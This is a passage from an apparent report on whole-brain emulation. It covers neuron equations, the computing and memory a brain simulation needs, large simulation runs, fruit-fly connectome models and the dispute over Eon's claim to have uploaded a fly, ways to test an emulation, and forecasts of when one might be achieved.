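If values tuned for one fly circuit transfer this badly to its mirror image, values tuned in a fly are unlikely to suit a human brain. The proposal would partly address this by transferring a rule that sets each neuron's values from the molecules in its own scan. Liu's mushroom-body model took its connection strengths from synapse counts and had no molecular information. Molecular labels might therefore solve the problem, but only if they capture the properties that matter. The mushroom body shows that a model can work while one of those properties is wrong.

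Differences between species add to the problem. Most worm neurons use graded signals instead of spikes, so zebrafish, which are vertebrates with spiking neurons, are a better starting point for mammals. Scientists could also test a rule directly in mice. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes a dataset from the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that matches recorded activity from nearly 12,000 neurons to their wiring. A convincing test would fit the rule in zebrafish and then predict the activity of those mouse neurons from their anatomy. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

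### Fitting a model to a living person

A different approach avoids destroying the brain by training a model, often called a digital twin, on a living person's brain activity. On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a large project of this kind, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team aims to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, and to train an AI model on it. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. The article adds that it remains unclear whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science.

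The team will use a powerful form of functional MRI, together with magnetoencephalography, which detects the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Both methods add together the activity of many cells, and even a measurement confined to one cubic millimetre of human cortex would combine about 16,000 neurons. The ambiguity between A and B would then exist within each measurement as well as between measurements, and researchers could not resolve it by stimulating single cells.

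A digital twin of this kind is a simulation, however well it predicts, and like the language model trained on a diary, it would lack any memory that never came up in its data. Unlike a connectome, though, it captures a working brain, including its neuromodulators, and researchers can check its predictions against the same person a week later, which is impossible after a destructive scan.

Recordings made during life could also help settle values that a later scan leaves open. The student and teacher networks support this idea for recordings of individual neurons, but not for averages over thousands of them. Doctors can record single neurons in people only in clinical settings, and only from very small patches of the brain.

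## The equations and computing power an emulation needs

Even with a complete map of a brain's connections and their strengths, an emulation would need equations for how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes, and a computer able to solve them for every neuron many times a second. Neuroscientists have several sets of equations to choose from, and the choice changes the amount of computing by a factor of ten thousand or more.

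### The simplest spiking neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire model goes back to work by Louis Lapicque in 1907. It is a point neuron, meaning that it treats the whole cell as one unit with a single voltage. Its equation is

τ du/dt = (E − u) + R·I(t).

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and du/dt is the rate at which it changes. E is the resting voltage, and the term E − u is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. I(t) is the current that arrives through the synapses at time t, and R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how many millivolts a given current can add. τ (tau) is a time constant; the larger it is, the more slowly the voltage responds. A separate rule produces the spikes. When u reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and sets u to a reset value.

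A computer solves the equation in small steps of length Δt, adding (Δt/τ) × (E − u + RI) to the voltage at each step. For example, a neuron might have a resting and reset voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −55 millivolts and a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and receive a steady current for which RI is 25 millivolts. With steps of 2 milliseconds, each step adds a fifth of (E − u + RI) to the voltage.

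| Time (ms) | Voltage at start (mV) | Leak, E − u | Input, RI | Change | Voltage at end (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | −70.0 | 0 | +25 | +5.0 | −65.0 |
| 2–4 | −65.0 | −5.0 | +25 | +4.0 | −61.0 |
| 4–6 | −61.0 | −9.0 | +25 | +3.2 | −57.8 |
| 6–8 | −57.8 | −12.2 | +25 | +2.6 | −55.2 |
| 8–10 | −55.2 | −14.8 | +25 | +2.0 | −53.2: spike, reset to −70.0 |

With a weaker current, for which RI is 12 millivolts, the voltage would level off at −58 and the neuron would never fire.

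The length of the steps affects the result. The exact solution reaches the threshold after 9.2 milliseconds, but the program detects this only at 10. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons that used steps of 1 millisecond. Over one simulated second, its voltages differed by about 5% from those in a run with steps a thousand times shorter, and the gap tends to widen over longer runs.

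The wiring enters through the current. For neuron i it is

Iᵢ(t) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t − dᵢⱼ),

a sum over every neuron j that connects to it. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection, negative if it inhibits. The function sⱼ is the pulse of current that follows each of j's spikes, and dᵢⱼ is the time a spike takes to arrive. A connectome shows which weights are not zero, but their values have to come from molecular labels or experiments. Each neuron has only one voltage but thousands of weights, so most of the computing goes into this sum.

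### Ion channels and branches

The integrate-and-fire model produces a spike because a rule tells it to. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, working from recordings of a squid's giant axon, published equations in which the spike arises from the movement of ions:

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃).

V is the membrane voltage, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are currents carried by sodium, by potassium and by a general leak. Each g is the largest conductance that the channels in question can provide, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows an equation of its own, such as

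dn/dt = a(V)(1 − n) − b(V)n,

where a and b are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close at a given voltage. When the voltage rises, m rises quickly and sodium rushes in, which pushes the voltage up further. Then h falls, n rises, and potassium flows out until the cell is back near rest.

This gives the shape of the spike and lets a modeller test what happens when a particular channel is missing or altered. It requires measured values for every type of channel.

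Neurons have branches, and the voltage at the tip of a dendrite can differ from the voltage in the cell body. A compartment model divides the cell into pieces, gives each its own equation, and adds a current between neighbours proportional to the difference in their voltages. It can represent a dendrite that responds strongly only when several inputs arrive close together, which a point neuron cannot do. Some models have thousands of compartments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report a view that two to five are enough in many situations.

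| Model | What it captures | Arithmetic operations per neuron, per millisecond of brain time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | When a neuron fires | 4–40 |
| Izhikevich (two variables, four parameters) | Also bursts and other firing patterns | 10–40 with coarse steps, up to thousands with fine ones |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | Also the spike's shape and the effects of particular channels | A few hundred to well over 1,000 |
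| Hodgkin-Huxley, several compartments | Also local signals in the dendrites | Grows with the number of compartments |

The most detailed simulations follow individual atoms. Even on powerful machines, they cover a few microseconds at most, whereas processes in an ion channel can take milliseconds or seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues expect atomic simulations to supply values for simpler models rather than to run a brain.

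### From a mouse neuron to a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron and its synapses in real time takes between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. They based the estimates on point neurons and on neurons with five compartments. The upper figure roughly matches the table, since five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments at 800 operations per millisecond each need 4 million a second. For point neurons, the voltage equation takes at most 40,000 operations a second, and the synapses account for the rest.

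Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the requirement for a whole brain.

| | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |

The human figures are minimum estimates if human neurons have more synapses than mouse neurons, as they do in the cortex. The human cortex has 164 trillion synapses among 16 billion neurons, or about 10,000 each, compared with about 4,400 per neuron in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. However, most human neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with few inputs, which lowers the average for the whole brain.

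The estimate also depends on how the program handles synapses. Many programs update every synapse at every step, typically 10,000 times per second of brain time. For a mouse neuron with 4,400 synapses, that means 44 million updates a second, eleven times the top of the range above. The lower figures fit an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Updating 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion human synapses at every step would take at least 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, event-driven methods can reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude, but the reduction is smaller in dense networks with high firing rates, and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to adapt because their voltages change continuously.

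Neither of the models behind these numbers includes long-term plasticity, neuromodulators or glial cells, so a brain run this way could not form new lasting memories. The numbers also exclude the computation needed to fit the model to data beforehand, for which nobody has a reliable general estimate.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain allow for much finer detail and range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. A requirement of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is in the lower half of that range but is still 300 to 4,000 times the mouse-based estimate. If the computation needed is proportional to the number of compartments, a brain would need 10²⁰ FLOP/s with about 1,500 compartments per neuron. Until experiments show which details matter, the requirement could plausibly be anywhere between the mouse-based estimate and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or higher.

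### Why memory and links limit the speed

Judged by arithmetic speed alone, the largest machines are already fast enough for the simpler models. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, at least five times the mouse-based estimate for a human brain. The original Colossus cluster, which xAI built for training AI models, has 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second. That figure is for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 64-bit numbers used in supercomputer ratings.

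Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic speed. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain, but its 288 gigabytes of memory are too few to hold the brain's state, which would take four to eight GPUs. A human brain would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 just to hold its state.

The chips running an emulation spend most of their time waiting for data. When a neuron fires, the program has to find its thousands of synapses, fetch the strength of each, and add a small number to each receiving neuron. The additions take almost no time, but the receiving neurons are scattered across the machine's memory, and many are on other chips. Peak arithmetic speed has also grown much faster than the speed of moving data, about threefold every two years compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. Over twenty years, that compounds to roughly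 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, measured the traffic in a human-sized simulation on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer with a peak of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Each process had to send spikes to an average of 19,000 others. The average message between processes was 357 bytes, but network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. The team bundled messages heading the same way, used the biological delays to send spikes early while the processors were busy with other work, and cut needless message sorting. Together, these changes improved overall performance by 59% to 262% over standard methods. The run still sustained only 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak of the machines it used.

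If a machine runs at 1% of its peak speed, a brain emulation that needs 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would require a peak of 2.6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The low end of that range is about LineShine's peak.

Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate spiking neurons, avoid some of this waste by storing synapses beside the circuits that use them. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Seventy-five such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take nearly 800 to hold 100 trillion synapses.

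An emulation would not have to run in real time. Sandberg and Bostrom count one as successful if it behaves like the original, even if it runs at a different speed. A slow one would be hard to talk to, though, and would need a simulated body and surroundings that ran equally slowly.

### From Blue Brain to human-sized runs

Henry Markram began the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, using an IBM supercomputer, to build a detailed model of a rodent's brain. In 2015 the project published a digital reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The model neurons had many compartments and realistic ion channels, but nobody had traced the connections between them, so an algorithm inferred these from the neurons' shapes and from statistics.

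Markram said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, and this ambition shaped the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter the following year criticising its aims and management, and the project later moved towards shared tools and infrastructure. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Human Brain Project* describes two pilot supercomputers that the project commissioned for neuroscience, one from Cray and one from IBM and NVIDIA. The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, but it supported software that others still use, including NEST, which has run test networks of a billion point neurons on ordinary processors.

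Later teams have run much larger networks.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual areas, on 32 GPUs (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point neurons | About 15 times slower than real time |
| Mouse cortex, on Fugaku (2025) | About 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments each | Up to 32 times slower |
| Fudan human-scale model, on 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 65 to 119 times slower |
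| CerebroSim, on LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | Not reported |

The macaque model comes from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). They also ran a randomly wired network of 230 million neurons on 1,024 GPUs, and calculated from its memory use that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex. The larger figure is a projection from a run about a hundredth of that size, though Futurism reported it as a demonstration of a network matching the cortex.

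The mouse model is the most detailed of these. The Allen Institute and Japanese partners built it from databases of cell types and of the fibres that link 86 regions, according to the institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Anton Arkhipov, who helped lead the project, told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, and that a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine.

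The mouse run also helps check the estimates. Feng and colleagues give its speed as about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it took the full 32 seconds per simulated second at that rate, each neuron used some 26 billion operations per second of brain time, about 6,500 times the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give. At that rate, simulating just the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Better software could lower that, but detailed neurons evidently need far more computation than a five-compartment estimate suggests.

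The Fudan model ran more slowly when its neurons fired more often. Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds at an average of 7 spikes per neuron per second, and 119 seconds at 30. The GPUs had about 224 terabytes of memory in total, or 2.6 kilobytes per neuron, at most a sixth of the mouse-based estimate. The model fit in this memory because it gave most cells few synapses, an average of 1,000 in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum, and, as Golosio and colleagues point out, did not store each synapse individually.

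CerebroSim gives a better test of the memory estimate. It needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes, which together hold about 2.7 petabytes, close to the estimate's upper figure of 2.6 petabytes. The paper does not report how much brain time the run covered, so its speed cannot be compared with the others.

### Why a human-sized network is not an emulation

The Fudan model's wiring comes from MRI scans of one author's brain. The scans tracked how water moves along nerve fibres, which gave the probability that two blocks of tissue are connected, but not the direction in which signals travel. A program then drew the individual connections at random. A new random seed would connect different neurons, and the scans could not show which version was closer to the author's brain.

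The team compared the model's activity with the author's. At rest, their blood-flow signals had an average correlation of 0.93. However, the researchers had fitted the model to those same signals, using a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each. If a network 430 times smaller can match the same recordings, the match is very little evidence about the wiring. The model did less well on a task in which the author rated how pleasant pictures were. The average correlation across the brain was 0.53, and the ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated at 0.58 with the real ones over 30 trials. The model did reproduce some activity averaged over thousands or millions of cells, but a person's memories are thought to depend on particular connections, and the model's connections are random.

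The random wiring also makes these runs easier than an emulation would be. Feng and colleagues developed a way to avoid storing synapses. When a neuron fires, the program gives a random-number generator the same seed as before, which reproduces the neuron's list of targets, strengths and delays. In a test on a small part of the network, this cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. The method works only because the synapses never change and don't have to match a real brain.

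Because a scanned connectome can't be regenerated from a random seed, the computer would have to store every connection. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits. Adding a strength and a delay brings the total to perhaps 8 bytes per synapse, or 0.8 to 8 petabytes for 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. If the emulation could learn, the program would also have to update those entries as it ran.

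Such networks are still useful for testing software that a future emulation would need, and for studying how large populations of neurons behave when, for example, inhibition weakens in epilepsy. But more computing power would not turn one into an emulation. Arkhipov cautioned in GeekWire that a model can run well and still be incomplete or wrong, and listed plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input among the things the mouse model lacks. In May 2026 the Allen Institute wrote that a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre, and that even then scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and molecules.

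## What simulated fly brains have done, and how to test an emulation

The fruit fly's brain is the largest anyone has fully mapped, and researchers have been simulating its wiring since 2024. The models get a surprising amount right with very simple neurons. But a simulated body can move convincingly on a screen even if the brain model contributes little, and anyone judging an uploaded mind would face the same problem.

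### Running the fly's wiring as a program

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a network of 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same threshold and time constants. They set the strength of the connection from one neuron to another as

w = s × n × 0.275 millivolts,

where n is the number of synapses between the two cells, and s is +1 if the sending neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. The signs came from software that predicts, from the electron microscope images, which transmitter each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's synapses appeared to release GABA or glutamate, the team made the neuron inhibitory. They made all the others excitatory, including cells that release dopamine or serotonin, which fit neither label well.

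The team adjusted only one value, the 0.275. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), at about 80% of its maximum rate. By the model's equations, a spike through a single excitatory synapse raises the receiving cell's voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts. About 160 of these synapses have to be active at the same moment to lift a resting neuron the 7 millivolts to its threshold.

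No neurons fire in the model until someone stimulates it. The researchers switched on the sensory neurons for sugar, water or bitter tastes, or for touch on the antennae, and recorded which other neurons fired. They then silenced the most active neurons one at a time to see which ones MN9 depended on. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 run out of 100 after they shuffled the connection strengths. The comparison somewhat favors the real wiring, because the team had tuned the free value on this same response.

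Predictions checked in living flies are better evidence. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, and when the team activated them with light in real flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis towards a weak sugar solution. The model also predicted that six neurons were necessary for responding to water, and silencing five of them in real flies weakened the response.

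### What the accuracy figures count

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is now head of engineering, has advertised the model as predicting motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy", in launch text reproduced by Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Shiu and colleagues wrote "greater than 90%". The higher figure probably comes from their largest experiment, in which they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies, and recorded whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. It was therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

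However, only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, so a rule that always answered "no" would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm.

| Predictions tested in living flies | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Activating 106 cell types | 106 | 101 (95%) |
| All other experiments | 58 | About 49 (84%) |
| Total | 164 | About 150 (91%) |

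Some of the errors have a likely explanation. Two of the cell types the model got wrong are inhibitory, and inhibition has no effect in a simulated brain where nothing is already firing. Another, called Usnea, seems to signal with peptides, which the model leaves out. The results also depend heavily on which synapses the model treats as excitatory and which as inhibitory. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory, false alarms in the large experiment rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

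### Eon's virtual fly

On 8 March 2026, Eon's chief executive called the company's new demonstration "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). Its video shows a digital fly walking towards food, stopping to groom its antennae, and eating. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the system's parts, which form a loop.

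| Link | What Eon used | What determines its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| World to senses | Contact with sugar or virtual dust switches on matching sensory neurons | Rates that Eon chose |
| Brain | The model that Shiu and colleagues built | Synapse counts and predicted transmitters |
| Vision | The model of the fly's visual system that Lappalainen and colleagues built | Wiring plus training; little effect on what the fly does |
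| Brain to body | A handful of neurons that carry commands out of the brain | Mappings that Eon chose by hand |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

The program runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, passes its commands to the body, runs the body for 15 milliseconds, and feeds the updated sensory input back to the brain. Two types of neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and another, oDN1, sets the forward speed. MN9 triggers feeding, and a few others trigger grooming.

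The brain model controls when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but not how its legs move. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control the leg movements, and the FlyWire map does not include them. In the demonstration, NeuroMechFly's controllers produce the steps and the grooming strokes. Eon Systems compares its command neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, and acknowledges that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

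*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the sharpest objection, that a short script could replace the whole connectome and produce much the same video. The script would only need to make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body that can already walk can turn even random signals into what looks like behaviour. The video is therefore no evidence either way about whether the brain model was doing anything sensible.

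Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining it. The 2024 model had the same score on its 164 predictions, and Andregg credits the result to the same four ingredients: connections, synapse counts, signs and simple neurons. If the figure comes from that model, it measures the accuracy of mostly yes-or-no predictions about feeding and grooming circuits in a brain without a body, not how closely the digital fly's walking, turning or foraging matches a real fly's. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates said that such a claim needed real data and clearly defined metrics.

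Kenneth Hayworth, who had advised Eon, said the company ignored advice not to announce an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Andregg stood by the claim, arguing that uploading comes in levels. Shiu was more cautious, saying in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and might better be called an embodied model.

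The same article describes a rebuttal by Bing Wen Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington. The team connected a simulation of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a digital fly's body through an artificial network, trained that network by reward (reinforcement learning), and got the fly to walk. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, whereas Eon's own account mentions imitation training and hand-chosen mappings. The rebuttal applies to any model with a trained part flexible enough to produce the behavior by itself. However, Brunton's team did not test a randomly wired network in place of the worm's, a control that the reviewers of *The digital sphinx* asked for. One reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm.

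### Models that include the nerve cord

Because the male fly map includes the nerve cord, a modeller can follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that drive the legs. The finished map, released on 3 September 2026, is free to download. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes what programmers did with it within days. One programmer, Alex Wormuth, fed frames from the shooting game *Doom* to sensory neurons, converted neural activity into game controls, and stimulated two dopamine cells whenever the player took damage. In another project, the network controlled Mario in *Super Mario 64* and repeatedly bumped him into walls.

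A *Minecraft* version shows how little is needed to run the map. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes how this version drops every connection with fewer than five synapses and gives the remaining neurons simple integrate-and-fire rules. The wiring fits in a 23-megabyte file. These projects show that the data are easy to use, but not that a fly's brain can play games, because the programmers decided which pixels excite which cells and which cells press which buttons. A scrambled network with the same inputs and outputs might do as well.

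In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 neurons of the male fly's leg system. They trained none of the connections and stimulated two command neurons that start forward walking. They then built 40 rewired networks that kept some features of the original, such as how many partners each neuron has. Nineteen of these could produce a stronger rhythm than the real wiring, so a walking-like rhythm is poor evidence that a model has the right connections.

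The real wiring did better at coordination. The muscles that extend a leg joint must alternate with those that bend it. On a score that is positive when the two groups alternate, the real network reached 0.31, and no rewired network exceeded 0.15. When the team swapped inputs between opposing muscle groups, the alternation disappeared, although each motor neuron received almost the same total input as before. A map of another male fly's nerve cord gave the same result with a smaller margin (0.17 against 0.08).

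Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, went further by putting a whole nervous system in a body. They used a map of a female fly with 172,433 neurons, kept the values from the 2024 model, and connected the network to the NeuroMechFly body through fixed rules instead of trained ones. The digital fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas. With a rewired network that preserved each neuron's sign and number of connections, it reached 18%. When it replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated start, without sensory input, it reached 2%.

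The 95% is less impressive than it looks, as Minnick and colleagues' own test shows. One of their rules sets how far the fly turns by multiplying the difference in odour between its left and right by a single number read from the mushroom body. That number is positive when the cells that promote approach outweigh those that promote avoidance. In a smaller arena, the fly could not reach any of three sources when its mushroom body was removed. With the mushroom body still missing, it reached all three once the number was fixed at a constant. The wiring supplied the correct number, which the rewired networks mostly failed to do, but a constant would have steered the fly just as well.

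Other researchers use the map only as the starting structure for a trainable network. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) keeps the male fly's neurons and the pattern of connections between them, but does not use synapse counts to set the initial connection strengths. Success at such tasks shows what a network with that structure can learn, but not what the fly's brain does.

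### What a convincing test would need

A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how its makers could have known the model was meaningless if they had not built it to be. There is no agreed answer. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field lacks standard criteria and call for tests that combine predictions of neural activity, responses to interference and behaviour in a body.

Predicting activity is the easiest test to standardise. Researchers fit a model to part of a recording and score it on a part not used for fitting. *ZAPBench* (2025) does this for a larval zebrafish, using recordings of more than 70,000 neurons. The first forecasting models beat simple baselines but left much room for improvement. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) did better by using the three-dimensional video itself instead of a separate signal for each neuron.

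These programs learn patterns in the recording and use no wiring, so even a perfect score would make them good simulations rather than emulations. The benchmark becomes more relevant to emulation once a model has to use the animal's anatomy. Fish Fire&Wire, the single-fish dataset that Januszewski and Jain describe, lets researchers test whether knowing the wiring improves forecasts.

Predicting responses to interference is harder, and the scoring needs care because always answering "no" is right 87% of the time. It also helps to set the criteria beforehand, as Minnick and colleagues did for 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, of which seven passed. The failures included the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, which could not drive its motor neuron because part of that connection is electrical and missing from the map. In the same study, the neuron DNa02, which turns a real fly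 towards the side being stimulated, turned the digital fly the wrong way when the rest of the network was silent.

A simulated animal's behaviour is evidence about its brain model only if that behaviour isn't already built into another part of the simulation, such as a controller trained to walk or a rule that steers towards food. A stronger test would put the model in situations its makers did not plan for and compare its choices with those of real animals. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that the model's internal activity should also match the real brain's, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular. An example is the activity that tracks which way a fly is facing.

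An emulation should also be able to learn. Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged. Minnick and colleagues added a learning rule that weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body when a punishment signal arrives while the cells that feed them are active. Before training, all 20 digital flies walked to an odour, and afterwards none did. But punishment without the odour had the same effect. About two-thirds of the model's odour-coding cells kept firing with no odour present, whereas in a real fly only 5% to 10% respond even to an odour. After the team cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, the flies avoided the odour only if it had accompanied the punishment. A test that checked only whether trained flies avoided the odour would have missed the fault.

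Each of these tests needs a comparison with altered wiring, and the details of that comparison can decide the result, as Liu found with the mushroom body. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) revisited claims that networks with a fly's wiring learn faster than random ones. The advantage largely disappeared when both networks started training from the same random values and the random one gave each neuron as many connections as it has in the fly. A fair control should change only the feature under test, and the modeller should tune the control as carefully as the network with the real wiring.

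### Testing a copy of one person

A fly model can be tested against other flies, because flies of the same type have similar wiring and behavior. The same kind of test would be enough for a generic human emulation, but an upload is supposed to be a particular person. Scanning destroys that person's brain before the upload runs, so the two can't be compared directly.

Testers would have to record the brain's activity before the scan destroys it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that recordings of a living brain can serve as a benchmark for a later model, provided that nobody used them to fit it. Recordings of human brains, though, are either coarse or limited to tiny patches. Even a good emulation would drift away from the recordings, so a fairer test is whether it differs from them by no more than the person's recordings from separate days differ from one another.

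Conversation is a weaker test than it seems, because a language model could imitate the person's humour and opinions. Questions about private memories are better, as long as someone can check the answers and they appear nowhere in the data that went into the model.

A patient could arrange a stricter version by memorising, some weeks before death, a random yes or no answer for each of 20 cards while a witness seals the list. An emulation without the memory would have to guess, with a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of getting all 20 right. Success would show that at least one ordinary memory had survived preservation, scanning and modelling, but not that the rest had. Failure would be harder to interpret, because any of these stages could have caused it, or the person might have forgotten the answers.

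Researchers could try the same idea in animals first. They could train some flies to avoid one odour and others to avoid a different one, then scan them. A team that did not know which fly was which would then predict each fly's preference from its emulation. This would test an individual's memory, whereas tests of the current fly models cover only what flies have in common.

Errors in the map could also look like individuality. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares wiring maps of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading and reports that differences introduced by reconstruction are about as large as those between individual flies. Its pilot models were also fragile. Scaling every connection up or down by 1%, whichever was worse, raised the median heading error from 3 to 21 degrees. If a human upload behaved oddly, testers would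 need to know whether the person had been like that or the tracing software had missed an axon. Destructive scanning can't be repeated on the same tissue, but separate teams could trace the same images and compare the resulting emulations. Any trait that appeared in only one of them would probably be an error.

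## Estimates of when a human brain could be emulated

Forecasts for the first emulation of a human brain range from the late 2040s to about 2125, partly because forecasters define success differently. Some dates are for a computer fast enough to run a brain model, others for a model that behaves like a human brain in general, and almost none for a copy of a particular person. Forecasters also disagree about how much biological detail a model needs, which nobody has settled even for a worm.

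### The roadmap's computing dates

Sandberg and Bostrom based the dates in their 2008 roadmap on computing power. For each level of detail, they estimated how much arithmetic a real-time emulation would need. They then extended the trend in computing prices to find the first year a $1 million machine could supply it.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s needed | Year a $1 million machine could supply it |
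|---|---|---|
| 3. Network population | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| 7. Proteome | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| 8. Protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

These dates imply that the amount of computing $1 million buys grows tenfold about every 3.7 years. The dates are useful only if someone has by then scanned a brain and found the right equations. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough, and that emulations of small mammals could come one to two decades earlier.

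The date estimated for level 4 has passed and was too early. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second of the kind brain simulations use, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Reaching 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 15,000 of these chips, and a $1 million budget would allow only $67 for each. The later dates are all based on the same price trend, so they are probably too early as well.

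### Where the 2064 date comes from

The 2008 roadmap gives 2063 as the year a $1 million machine could run a level 9 model. Writers on AI sometimes quote a 50% chance of human emulation by 2064, and a 2026 review credits that figure to the roadmap. The roadmap gives no such probability, and 2063 is its closest date.

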